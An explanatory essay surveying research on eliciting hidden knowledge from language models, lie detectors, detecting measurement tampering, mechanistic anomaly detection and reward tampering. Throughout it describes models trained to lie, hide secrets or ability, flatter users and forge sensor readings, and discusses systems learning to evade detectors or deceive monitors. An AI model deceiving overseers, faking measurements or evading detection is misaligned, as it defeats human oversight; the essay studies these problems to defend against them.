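In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 language models, all small by current standards, to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" did. In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name was trained to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, only on easy questions with Alice's name and tested them on hard questions with Bob's.

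Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On the hard questions, probes that had learned Bob's mistakes averaged 0.53, and probes trained and tested on Alice's correct answers averaged 0.87. The best method closed 75% of that gap, reaching about 0.79. When the questions weren't harder than the ones in training, it closed 89%.

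Mallen and colleagues point out that when Alice's name was in the prompt, a probe could succeed in training by finding either the correct answer or what the model was about to say. The SmartVault's training data has the same kind of ambiguity. In the middle layers of the networks, the probes mostly found the correct answer, without any special penalty. But the models were working on sums and similar questions in terms that people share, so the result is little evidence about a predictor with unfamiliar concepts. Two methods that looked for the pattern without labels closed only 15% and 36% of the gap when they had Alice's and Bob's examples together.

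Later studies tried to get the answer in words. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed a coded instruction, and one gave advice that fitted the user's gender. The most effective methods had the model continue a text that began with an admission, such as "My secret is:". Examining the models' internal activity also helped consistently, but less.

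Artificial secrets like these may be unusually easy or hard to uncover. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) instead used models whose developers had trained them to avoid or misstate certain facts. They asked Chinese models 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. Across ten answers to each question, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model revealed 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to these subjects, it revealed 73%. The new training data didn't contain the missing facts, so the model must have had them already.

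Simpler methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Showing a model 16 of its own truthful answers to other questions led it to give many more facts. But no method removed all the falsehoods.

It is less clear that the fine-tuning taught honesty. Casademunt and colleagues found that training on an ordinary set of chat examples also made answers more truthful, though by less, perhaps because any further training weakens the censorship. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports that, on the same 90 questions, fine-tuning models on answers to unrelated questions changed their behaviour by the same amount whether the labels were true or false. The 73% is good evidence that the knowledge was there and that the censorship was easy to undo, but weak evidence that training on honest examples selects a direct translator.

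### Does honesty training reach new kinds of lies?

A reporter for the vault would have to learn from tampering that people recognised and apply what it learned to tampering they missed. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues tested something close to this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026). They got open-weight models to lie in 12 settings, for example by hiding how well they could play chess or by changing an answer to please the user. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied, training on half of the types of lie and testing on the rest.

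On the types of lie in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, hardly better than asking a model that had no such training. More variety in the training data didn't help. Detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike, such as two in which a model pretended to lack an ability. So they had probably learned the outward signs of particular lies.

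This counts against the hope that a reporter will generalise from easy cases to hard ones. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning when simply asked about the lies. That may not solve the problem, because models did better when asked whether *another* AI had lied. A model judging a transcript from the outside doesn't need to use private knowledge of its own actions. It may only be reading the transcript as a perceptive person would, and a very good human simulator could do the same.

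Some of the test models may also not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green lies only if it still represents the sky as blue. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) found that many existing test models don't clearly meet this condition, which makes both good and bad results from lie detectors hard to interpret. According to a post of the same name about the study, the team examined seven families of these models and found only limited evidence of a hidden true belief in most of them. The team built 13 new models and used their written reasoning to check what they believed. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that when developers use a lie detector in training, the model may become honest or may learn to evade the detector.

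### The worst case in 2026

The theoretical problem is still unsolved. One recent approach, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), tells a language model during training how good the oversight of each example was. In use, developers ask for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. ARC's reply to contest entries with a similar idea still applies. No ideal evaluator labelled any of the training data, so the model could extrapolate to an evaluator who is better than any in the data but can still be wrong about the diamond, or it could treat the unfamiliar description as an error in the data. The approach might well improve real models, but it doesn't rule out either of these failures.

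When ARC announced the contest, it suspected that better data alone would never be enough, and that a solution would have to depend on a model's structure as well as its behaviour. The impossibility theorem from Friedl and colleagues, which covers training on feedback about behaviour alone, supports the suspicion that better data isn't enough. In their version of the problem, developers may choose the training environment, data, reward and algorithm, and they succeed if they produce a capable agent that accurately reports its beliefs, including beliefs about things the developers can't observe. The theorem doesn't rule out strategies that also use a model's internal workings. ARC's penalties on complexity, on computing time and on reading values that the predictor computes late, such as the video, are strategies of this type, but each still has a counterexample.

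## Can tampering be detected from a model's internal workings?

A reporter for the vault would have to answer any question truthfully. Developers could do without one if they only want to know whether good readings come from real success or from tampering. They could instead look for a difference in how a model arrives at its prediction of those readings. Roger and colleagues, whose 2023 benchmark paper introduced the terms "real positive" and "fake positive", ran the first systematic test of this approach.

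### A diamond in a list

The data consist of trusted and untrusted cases. Trusted cases are simple enough for people to rule out tampering, so all their measurements are correct. Untrusted cases are harder and more varied, and some involve tampering, but nobody knows which. A detector may learn from the measurements in both sets, but it never gets the true outcome of an untrusted case. Developers could get data like these by first training a system to imitate people, whose actions they understand, and then using reinforcement learning to get better results from actions they can't follow.

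The researchers know the true outcomes and use them to score the detectors by AUROC, as in the experiments with quirky models. Here AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake positive. Roger and colleagues also trained detectors on the true outcomes, and their score serves as a ceiling for the other methods.

In the simplest of the four datasets, the vault is a list in a short Python program. Code for a protector and a robber changes the list, and the program then takes three measurements: the highest shine of any object in the vault, the highest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". A diamond has a shine and a hardness of 5. One fake positive works like this:

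| Step | In the vault | Shine | Hardness | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | diamond | 5 | 5 | "Diamond" |
| The protector puts a hard rock at the front and makes the shine reading and the description permanent | rock, diamond | 5 | 5 | "Diamond" |
| The robber takes the last object | rock | 5 | 5 | "Diamond" |

In a similar program, the protector puts a piece of shiny glass at the end of the list and the robber takes the glass. The final readings are the same, but the diamond is still there.

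A language model reads the program without its output and learns to predict the three readings. To do this well for thousands of programs, it presumably has to track what is in the list, so its internal activity may contain the information a detector needs. Each version of the dataset has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training programs. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, and 15% have readings that disagree. In the rest, all three readings indicate that the diamond is gone.

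The other datasets are less tidy:

- **Generated stories.** An AI has to earn a sum of money by a deadline and describes its plan. An auditor will check the bank's website, phone the bank and examine the transactions. In the fake positives, the AI typically plans to forge what the auditor sees. GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the "true" outcome.
- **Text properties.** A language model edits a text according to a list of conditions. If the last condition holds, the edits add joy, confident predictions and a reference to a film, and the measurements check for these three things. Edits that other conditions trigger can produce the same signs.
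- **Function correctness.** The measurements are tests of a short program. In one fake positive, a function for adding two numbers simply doubles the first, and the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

### Learning to spot fakes without labels

The simplest method trains a model on trusted cases to predict whether all the readings are good. In those cases, "the readings are good" and "the diamond is there" are either both true or both false, so the model could learn to predict either one. Another simple method trains the model to predict the readings in both trusted and untrusted cases. This training doesn't require the model to separate real positives from fake ones, though its predictions may be less confident for the fakes.

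Most of the other methods train a probe on this second model's internal activity without changing the model. Training the probe only on trusted cases leaves the same ambiguity as before, so Roger and colleagues looked for other sources of information.

One source is disagreement between readings. Suppose the protector only adds the rock. After the robbery, the hardness reading is still 5, but the shine reading and the description show no diamond. A real diamond would have affected all three, so something like tampering must have happened. Probing for evidence of tampering trains a probe to separate such cases from trusted ones, then applies it to cases where every reading is good. This works if successful tampering looks similar to failed tampering inside the network.

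The "dirtiness" probe is trained to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones. Many untrusted positives are real, so this is not the same as separating real from fake. But if fakes are stranger than real successes, the probe should score them as more likely to be untrusted.

Probing after concept erasure first removes the information about whether all the readings are good. If *d* is the difference between the network's average activity for good readings and its average for other readings, in the untrusted data, and *n* is *d* scaled to length 1, the method replaces each pattern of activity *z* with

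*z* − ⟨*z*, *n*⟩*n*,

where ⟨*z*, *n*⟩ measures how far *z* extends in the direction of *n*. It then trains a probe on the trusted cases. Suppose the network stores each case as two numbers. The first is 10 if all the readings are good and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the diamond is there and 0 otherwise. An ordinary probe gives a real positive 10.05 and a fake one 9.95, a difference that a little noise would hide. If one positive in five is fake, as in the diamond data, erasing *d* leaves real positives at about 0.2, missing diamonds at 0 and fakes at −0.8. The gap between real and fake is now ten times as large.

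Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole network. The network still learns to predict each reading separately from all the cases, but it learns to predict "all the readings are good" only from trusted cases and from untrusted cases in which at least one reading is bad. It therefore never has to connect signs of tampering to the "all good" prediction, and may base that prediction only on whether the diamond is there.

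### How close did the detectors come?

| Dataset | Model | AUROC for predicting whether all readings are good | Best result at telling real from fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 350 million parameters | 0.93 | Evidence of tampering, 0.93 |
| Generated stories | 1.4 billion | 0.91 | Evidence of tampering, far below a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Text properties | 7 billion | 0.75 | Evidence of tampering, clearly below the ceiling |
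| Function correctness | 2 billion | 0.80 | No method clearly beats the simplest ones, and the ceiling is much higher |

On the diamond data, the dirtiness probe scored 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The paper is inconsistent about how good these results are. Its results section states that no method comes close to the ceiling, but its summary of the datasets describes four methods as close to matching it. The discussion repeats the summary's claim and extends it to the stories, where it fits the reported results even less well.

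The best diamond probe is at most 0.07 below the ceiling, since the ceiling cannot exceed 1. That is close, but the probe still ranks a fake positive above a real one in 7% of pairs. A detector trained on true outcomes might make far fewer of these mistakes.

A developer also needs a cut-off score below which to reject a case. If the scores of real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.93, a cut-off that lets through 5% of fakes also rejects about a third of real successes. In the diamond data, this would reduce the share of fakes among accepted positives from 20% to about 2%. That would be a big improvement for training, though 2% may be too many if a single fake could do serious harm. Developers can estimate the cut-off without labels by treating the scores as a mixture of two bell curves. When Roger and colleagues used this method with a target of letting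 through 5% of fakes, the two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

The test was easier than it might seem, because Roger and colleagues left out of the validation data cases where the diamond was safe but someone had interfered with a measurement. A detector could therefore succeed by recognising either the diamond or the tampering. Scrambling the words and symbols of the code hardly changed the results, which suggests that the model relied more on patterns in the data than on understanding Python. Exclusion fine-tuning worked fairly well on the diamonds, but its rationale may be wrong, because a simpler version that didn't follow that rationale scored 0.90.

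Today's best models could probably solve some of these tasks if asked directly, since the true outcomes for the stories came from GPT-4's answers to direct questions. Roger and colleagues deliberately used small models and ruled out such questions to imitate a future case in which a model has information that no person has. In that case, a direct question might produce an answer about what people would believe.

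Their best method showed a version of that failure. In one variant of the stories, each text stated whether the auditor would find signs of tampering, and the probe for evidence of tampering failed. It had probably learned "the auditor will find evidence", which matches its training data perfectly but is false for a successful fake. Training a whole model from scratch on the same distinction worked much better, with scores of up to 0.95.

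In 2026, Anthropic found a similar problem with methods for locating a concept, such as truth, inside a model. Researchers added features such as sycophancy and punctuation to math problems, and these features were unrelated to which solutions were correct. The methods did worst when the added feature was most prominent to the model, and combining several probes helped only occasionally.

One response is to learn several concepts at once, as *Diversify and Disambiguate* does, instead of hoping that the right one is the most prominent. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes another such method, but someone would still have to choose between the concepts.

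### What failed attempts leave behind

Roger and colleagues think tampering should be easier to detect than hidden knowledge in general, because a failed attempt to tamper can leave inconsistent readings. Suppose a system is meant to protect a diamond, but the diamond is gone and the system has hacked only one of two cameras. One camera shows the diamond and the other shows an empty pedestal. If the system had honestly tried to protect the diamond and failed, both cameras would be more likely to show that it was gone. So even if people never recognise a perfect fake, they can collect imperfect ones and train a detector on them.

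A detector can examine the workings of a model that predicts the readings, but not those of the world itself. So the argument also requires the model, when it considers a plan to tamper, to in some sense treat inconsistent readings as a real possibility, even if it expects the plan to succeed. Roger and colleagues aren't sure that this idea is fully coherent.

*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a later essay from the same project, compares tampering with the broader problem of training a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor. OpenAI had tried methods that rely on the truth being more prominent inside the strong model than the supervisor's opinions, and these helped on some tasks but not reliably. According to the essay, detection is substantially more likely to work for tampering because tampering has extra structure to exploit,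 though nobody has precisely defined that structure, so it is hard to tell whether a given dataset has it.

A more practical difficulty is that inconsistent readings become rarer as a system gets better at tampering. Suppose a system tries to fool three sensors, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*. The readings disagree with probability

1 − *q*³ − (1 − *q*)³.

That is 27% of attempts if *q* is 0.9, about 3% if it is 0.99, and about 0.3% if it is 0.999. Training also penalises the failures, so it removes the evidence that the detector needs. Roger and colleagues suggest having people stage partial tampering, or training a copy of the system in a safer environment with a weaker penalty for inconsistent readings. Either might work if the staged failures resemble the system's own attempts closely enough in its internal workings.

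Tampering by other people can also cause detection errors. If a thief attacks the cameras and the system defends them, there was a real chance of inconsistent readings even though the system did its job. The detector could misclassify this as an attack by the system, and training would then discourage the system from defending the cameras.

### Training against the detector

Nothing in the benchmark tried to evade detection, because the researchers had written or generated all the cases beforehand. If a developer used the detector to lower a system's reward, the system would have an incentive to evade it. One commenter on the essay objects that such training teaches a system both to avoid tampering and to avoid getting caught, and that a smart enough system will end up doing the second. One reply is that the detector uses the model's own internal activity, so it could improve along with the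 model. The benchmark provides no evidence for either the objection or the reply.

The same commenter suggests that some kinds of tampering may be easier to detect than others. Rewriting the code that computes a reward is very different from doing the task, so a detector might separate the two clearly. But there can be a continuum between manipulating a person who rates the work and serving that person well. If a detector penalises the manipulation that people recognise, the system may learn a kind that is slightly harder to recognise. I find this distinction more useful than a general prediction about whether detection will work, because it suggests trying detectors first on altered tests and faked camera images.

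### Tasks without good measurements

Even with a perfect tampering detector, developers can learn only whether their measurements mean what they usually mean. That is enough only if the measurements are a good way to judge the task when nobody interferes with them. A power plant meets this condition fairly well. Its operators can meter the electricity in several places, and a system that secretly bought power instead of generating it would have to falsify many records.

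Roger and colleagues expect detection to handle nearly all cases in which the aim is to learn one concrete fact, such as whether the diamond is there, as long as people could measure that fact reliably without interference. The claim is plausible with that condition, but many of the tasks people most want from advanced AI don't meet it, because no robust set of separate measurements exists for them. Roger and colleagues give the example of alignment research. If people can recognise a finished solution but can't judge the steps towards it, a system could produce worthless intermediate work without tampering with any measurement, and the detector would correctly report no tampering. Their method also covers only effects that appear soon enough to use in training, perhaps within a week.

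### The same readings for a different reason

Trusted data can help in another way. When the three readings are good in a trusted case, they are good because the diamond is there. In a fake positive, the same readings have a different cause. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano proposed in 2022, tries to find why a model predicts good readings in normal cases and to flag any case where it predicts them for a different reason. People wouldn't have to understand either reason.

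In the trusted diamond data, each of the three readings is good half the time, and all three are good together in half the cases. If the readings were independent, that would happen in only one case out of eight. The natural explanation is that the model determines whether the diamond is there and uses the answer to predict all three readings. For a new case, a detector would look at how the model arrived at the first reading and check whether the same explanation also predicts the other two. It would if the diamond were really there, but not if the shine reading had been faked, because changing that reading gives no reason to expect a hard object in the vault.

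But the model may not work this way. It might predict each reading separately, without computing a shared answer about the diamond. Or it might represent diamonds differently in complicated cases, so that a success without tampering also looks like an anomaly. This second possibility, in which the predictor learns another way of predicting, was also a problem for ARC's reporters.

Existing detectors mostly replace the search for reasons with statistics. A common one measures how far a new pattern of activity *z* is from the average trusted pattern μ:

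*D*² = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ).

Here Σ describes how much trusted activity varies in each direction. If activity normally varies by 1 in one direction and by 0.1 in another, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to *D*² in the first direction and 25 in the second. This score, the squared Mahalanobis distance, shows that a case is unusual, but not that the readings are good for an unusual reason.

### Anomaly detectors on quirky models

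EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reported strong early results with "quirky" models, which apply a faulty rule to "Bob's" examples. The group trained a detector on normal examples only, then tested whether it could recognise Bob's. The detector's AUROC averaged 0.95, and nearly 0.99 for models that had learned the faulty rule well.

Part of that success came from the names, because every normal example contained "Alice" and a detector could do well by noticing that the name was missing. To prevent this, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used 16 names for each kind of behaviour. The detectors learned from easy questions with four of the normal names, and the test used hard questions with names they hadn't seen. On nearly every task, the Mahalanobis detector did no better than before, and often much worse.

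The table shows average scores over all the detectors for some tasks on which both models had learned the faulty rule.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic with both models but did no better than chance on sentiment. Their success on city populations depended on the model. Johnston and colleagues point out that the detectors generally did worse with Llama, the more capable model. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Llama had often learned the faulty rules only weakly.

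Access to unlabelled test cases helped. The best detector that could use them averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, compared with 0.85 and 0.76 for the best detectors that had only trusted cases. Performance with only trusted cases matters more for preventing disasters, because the detector has to catch a behaviour the first time it occurs. Developers can use unlabelled examples of past behaviour to reduce routine tampering over time.

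Combining detectors may not add much. Most of those that read the model's activity separated cases in nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some of their scores. Another type estimates how much each internal component affects the answer, which comes closer to finding why the model gave it. Its scores differed more from the others, with a correlation of 0.60 in one comparison, and it sometimes did modestly better than chance where the others failed. But it was worse overall, and simply combining the two types didn't improve results.

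The detectors also flagged many of Bob's examples when his faulty rule happened to give the right answer. A detector that responds to differences in how the model reaches its answers should do this, but so would one that had picked up some remaining trace of the names. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations. It also involves no attempt at concealment, since the model only switches rules in response to a name.

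### From distances to explanations

ARC's researchers want formal explanations of a network's behaviour, which would be stronger than a measure of distance. A computer should be able to find and check these explanations, even if no person can read them. The researchers call the reasoning behind them a heuristic argument. They start by treating quantities as independent and revise their estimate whenever they find a reason for the quantities to be related, as with the three readings above. Roger and colleagues describe exclusion fine-tuning as the simplest attempt to use this intuition, and it failed on three of their four datasets. Exclusion fine-tuning doesn't construct an explanation, so its failure counts more against the shortcut than against the theory.

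In a related part of the programme, researchers try to estimate how likely a model is to do something catastrophic that no test has ever triggered. For the estimate to be useful, they have to describe a range of realistic inputs on which the behaviour isn't vanishingly rare, without knowing what would trigger it. A deceptive model could wait for a signal that no such description would include. If developers trained the model to lower the estimate, the estimate would also have to be very reliable, or training might exploit its errors.

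Detectors that don't look inside the model have done well on records of real agents. *MALT* (2025), a dataset of natural and prompted behaviours from METR, which evaluates AI systems, includes tests of language models instructed to read what an agent did. The best of these monitors reached AUROC scores of 0.96 and 0.91. These scores don't measure progress since the diamond probe's 0.93, because the data, behaviours and models are all different. Such monitors also depend on the record containing something that a careful reader would recognise as tampering. A video of a perfect screen contains nothing like that, whereas the programs in the diamond dataset include the line of code that fixes the shine reading.

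## Can a goal be defined over the world instead of the sensors?

A detector looks for fakes that a system has already made or planned. Taylor and colleagues, who introduced the example of food in a room, also sketched a way to give the system a goal that a fake doesn't satisfy, so it has no reason to make one.

### Three states of the room

The system first learns a model of the world from its observations. At any moment, the model's estimate of the world is a state *S*, which may consist of millions of numbers. A person then puts a real sandwich in the room while the system watches, and the designers save the model's inferred state as the goal state, *G*. The designers don't need to know what the numbers in *G* mean, because they know there was a sandwich.

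The system also needs a way to tell how similar other states are to *G*. A function φ compresses each state into a short list of numbers, and a state's score is minus the squared distance between its list and the list for *G*:

*U*(*S*) = −‖φ(*S*) − φ(*G*)‖².

The highest possible score is 0. Whether a fake can reach it depends on φ, and Taylor and colleagues compare three states to show how:

- In state A, the system has put a sandwich in the room.
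- In state B, it has put a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button.
- In state C, it has unplugged the camera and the scale and connected itself to a virtual world in which there is a sandwich.

If φ recorded only the current readings, all three states would score 0. Taylor and colleagues instead propose choosing φ so that *future* readings are easy to predict from it, whatever actions the system might take. Suppose the system moves the camera. In A, the sandwich still looks like a sandwich, while in B it turns out to be a picture on paper. (The 2016 text accidentally swaps A and B here.) For both results to be predictable from φ, it has to give A and B different numbers.

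For example, let φ consist of the probability that a moved camera would still show a sandwich and the probability that the scale would show a sandwich's weight.

| State | φ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *G*, the example | (1, 1) | 0 |
| A, real sandwich | (1, 1) | 0 |
| B, picture and rock | (0, 1) | −1 |
| C, virtual world | (1, 1) | 0 |

For B to lose a point, the system only has to predict what would happen if it moved the camera. In principle, the method therefore works against any fake that some available action would expose. This includes a replica that looks right from every angle but is hollow inside, as long as the system could cut it open.

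### The delusion box

The virtual world in state C is a delusion box, a device that gives an agent direct control over its own inputs. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) introduced the term. A system can program its box so that every future action produces the same readings as it would in A. φ can then predict future readings without distinguishing A from C.

Taylor and colleagues suggest also looking at the past. One moment before C, the system could still have backed out and seen that there was no sandwich. The readings expected from that earlier state differ from those expected from A, so φ should place the two states far apart. If the designers also require φ to change slowly, C must be close to the earlier state and therefore far from A. For example, if the earlier state is at a distance of 10 from A and φ can move by at most 1 per step, C is at least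 9 away from A and scores −81 or less.

The argument assumes that the system enters the box suddenly. A system that replaced its inputs gradually could enter it in ten steps, each within the limit. The limit also applies to honest work, so φ can't register a real sandwich arriving any faster than it registers entry into the box. Taylor and colleagues call the approach worth exploring and say it still needs formalising and testing.

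### When can an agent learn a reward it never sees?

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* explains more generally why C is so difficult. It considers agents whose reward depends on things they don't directly perceive, as when someone donates to a malaria charity and never sees the people it saves. Suppose two states have different rewards but lead to the same observations whatever the agent does. If the agent doesn't already know which state is better, it can't learn this from experience, even if it can never make an irreversible mistake.

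The essay's solution is to define states by their observable consequences. Two states count as the same if every course of action leads to the same observations with the same probabilities from either one. This definition distinguishes A from B but not from C, so no reward function over such states can favour the sandwich over the box.

The essay proves that if a reward function varies continuously over these states and treats a mixture of states as a lottery between them, there is always an experiment whose result equals, on average, the reward of the state in which it began. The experiment can damage the thing it checks. In one example, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to look at them sets off machinery that ruins them. Similarly, biting into a sandwich to check that it is food uses up some of the sandwich. The essay also proves a limit on how much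 reward an agent loses while learning, provided that its experiments take a bounded time on average and it can't get permanently trapped. The second condition fails if the agent can enter a delusion box that has no exit.

A wider class of reward functions depends on the agent's history as well as its current state. Under such a function, an agent that remembers unplugging its camera can value C less than A, which is what Taylor and colleagues wanted from slow features. But an agent that forgets its history may never be able to estimate its reward again, and somebody still has to choose the function.

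### Reward as evidence

Instead of choosing a function, designers could have the agent work out which one they meant, with the reward as a clue. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, adapted the theoretical agent AIXI so that it learns a utility function over states of the world. A utility function assigns each state a number for how good it is. According to Taylor and colleagues, the designers of such an agent must supply three things:

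1. the form that a state of the world takes,
2. a prior probability for each possible utility function,
3. a model of how utility functions, events and observations are related.

For the food in the room, the third item has to include how likely the person is to press the button for every possible object, including replicas. If those probabilities are right, the agent learns nothing from a stuck button and so gains nothing by jamming it. The LessWrong forum post *value learners and wireheading* warns that this protection can fail in a variant that starts with one utility function and updates it by fixed rules. Such an agent could drift towards something like wireheading (taking control of its own reward signal).

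In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) tried to do without most of the third item. They first show what happens if an agent treats every reward as reliable evidence. In their example, a chess-playing agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to "losing is worth −1" and 1/3 to "losing is worth +1", and a neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent can also fix its sensor so that it always reads 1. If it does this and loses on purpose, it sees a reward of 1 for a lost game, concludes that losing is good, and expects a utility of 1. They prove that such an agent values its actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser would.

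Their remedy compares two forecasts for each state that an action might lead to. One is the agent's forecast of what the sensor will read. The other is what the reward should be, given the agent's uncertainty about the utility function. For a lost game with a fixed sensor, the first forecast gives a reward of 1 for certain, but the second gives it a probability of only 1/3. The agent may take only actions for which the two forecasts agree. They prove that the value of an action *a* is then

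*V*(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) · P(*u*) · *u*(*s*),

where the sum runs over states *s* and utility functions *u*. The sensor reading no longer appears in the formula. Losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

The same rule can exclude a fake sandwich. Suppose the agent gives equal probability to "food is good" and "anything that looks like food is good", and predicts with certainty that the person will press the button for a replica. Its sensor forecast then gives the replica a reward of 1 with certainty, but the second forecast gives that reward a probability of 1/2, so the rule forbids the replica. Both forecasts give a real sandwich a reward of 1. If the designers left "food is good" off the list, the forecasts would also agree about the replica, and the rule would no longer exclude it.

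So the designers still have to supply the list of utility functions, defined over the agent's own representation of the world. The prior probabilities of those functions must also match the sensor forecast wherever nobody has tampered. Everitt and Hutter suggest calculating them from a few states known to be free of tampering. In their toy model, with ten utility functions and seven possible rewards, two well-chosen states were enough. An ordinary agent there always chose a state with a sensor fixed at the maximum, while the constrained agent usually had only states without tampering to choose from. The proof and the toy model both cover an agent that acts once and receives one reward.

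The talk *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) applies the idea mainly to people and animals. On this view, pleasant tastes and similar signals are evidence of a hidden quantity called basic value, much as light on the retina is evidence of distance. A person who produces such a signal artificially creates something like an optical illusion, and can discount it if they know its source. De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent that treats these signals as evidence doesn't wirehead.

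That conclusion requires the agent to have a model of how its signals depend on basic value. Designers would have to supply this model, along with hypotheses about basic value. De Font-Reaulx shows that a simpler learner, which just adjusts its estimates after each signal, needs neither if the signal is right on average at every step. It fails if the signal is systematically misleading, for example if healthy eating is what matters but the signal responds to sugar. A replica that fools the labeller every time also makes the signal systematically misleading, and a learner with no model of where its signals come from can't discount them.

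### Steering one's own education

An agent that acts while still learning its goal can influence what it learns. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as their goal. The child can expect 10 points if the goal is to become a banker and 1 if it is to become a doctor.

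If the parents are sure to agree, the child can only find out what they think. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process uninfluenceable, because the goal depends on facts about the world that the child can't change. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this process riggable.

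An agent may give up points to rig what it learns. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 2 points whatever the child becomes. Asking the father would then be better by the standards of either career. The child still asks the mother, because that leads to being a banker with 8 points, while asking the father leads to being a doctor with 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that agents with riggable learning processes can accept a guaranteed loss like this on every goal they might learn.

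Requiring that the agent can't shift the goal on average isn't enough. In another example, a coin decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can swap the goals but not the colours, so that its goal becomes a win for its opponent. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process isn't riggable. The agent still swaps them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Everitt and Hutter's rule also keeps beliefs about the goal the same on average, but their one-step setting leaves no later moves in which an agent could benefit from a swap.

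An uninfluenceable process prevents this kind of steering, but it doesn't guarantee that the goal is right. The agent could be learning what the labeller would say about a sandwich instead of whether the sandwich is there.

### Which cause is the goal?

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, describes the problem as one of communication. A teacher holds strawberries up to a webcam, and the system receives pixels. The teacher means that something that caused these pixels is a strawberry. If the system interprets the goal as being about the pixels themselves, it can achieve that goal with a picture of a strawberry. Yudkowsky therefore wants goals that refer to the causes of sense data.

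As a small version of the problem, he asks for a program with a causal model of its environment. The program must be able to learn concepts at any level of the model, including the pixels, and pursue one of them as its goal. It must be able to deceive its own senses or make fake objects, and it succeeds if it still pursues only the real thing.

But the pixels in a picture of a strawberry have many causes, including the fruit, the light, and the teacher's decision to hold the fruit up. The pointers problem is how to make a goal refer to the cause people mean when that cause is represented in a model the system built itself.

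*Stable Pointers to Value II* considers a system that learns to build bridges. If a classifier learns to recognise bridges from camera images, the system can play a video of a bridge to its own camera. Trainers can add examples of such tricks, labelled as failures, but they would have to anticipate every trick. The essay then proposes that the system learn a model of the world purely to make predictions, and that a classifier separately learn which states of that model contain a bridge. The classifier might then reject even an unfamiliar trick because the plan doesn't involve building anything. If the model changes, trainers can refit the classifier to the same examples.

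But the labellers are part of the world too, so a good model includes them. "A situation that people labelled as a bridge for this system" also describes states of the world, and it fits the examples at least as well as "a bridge" does. Here "labelled" refers to the labels people actually gave, not the ones they would give. No further example can refute this hypothesis, because the example's label would have to differ from the label people gave it. The goal state *G* has a similar weakness. It contains a sandwich, but also a person who has just put it there for the system to see, and a single example doesn't show which of these matters.

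The essay suggests asking people about imaginary worlds, including ones with bridges but no labellers. The two hypotheses give different answers in those worlds, so people's answers could distinguish between them. The system would first have to describe its hypotheses and the imaginary worlds in terms people understand, which is hard. One commenter found it frustrating that a good world model and a set of examples don't guarantee the right goal. The reply was that fixing this kind of mistake seems to require changing how the system gets feedback.

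### Removing the routes to tampering

Everitt and colleagues, in their 2021 work on reward tampering, take a different approach. They assume that an agent will do whatever raises its reward, and ask how to make tampering useless for that purpose. Their tool is a causal diagram, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. For the food in the room, a simplified diagram contains three routes from action to reward:

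- action → food in the room → reading → reward
- action → how the sensors work → reading → reward
- action → reward program → reward

The first route is the intended one. The second covers the printed picture, the tricked labeller and the delusion box. The third covers rewriting the program that turns readings into reward. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if a route runs from its action through that thing to the reward. Even if such a route exists, tampering may not increase the reward.

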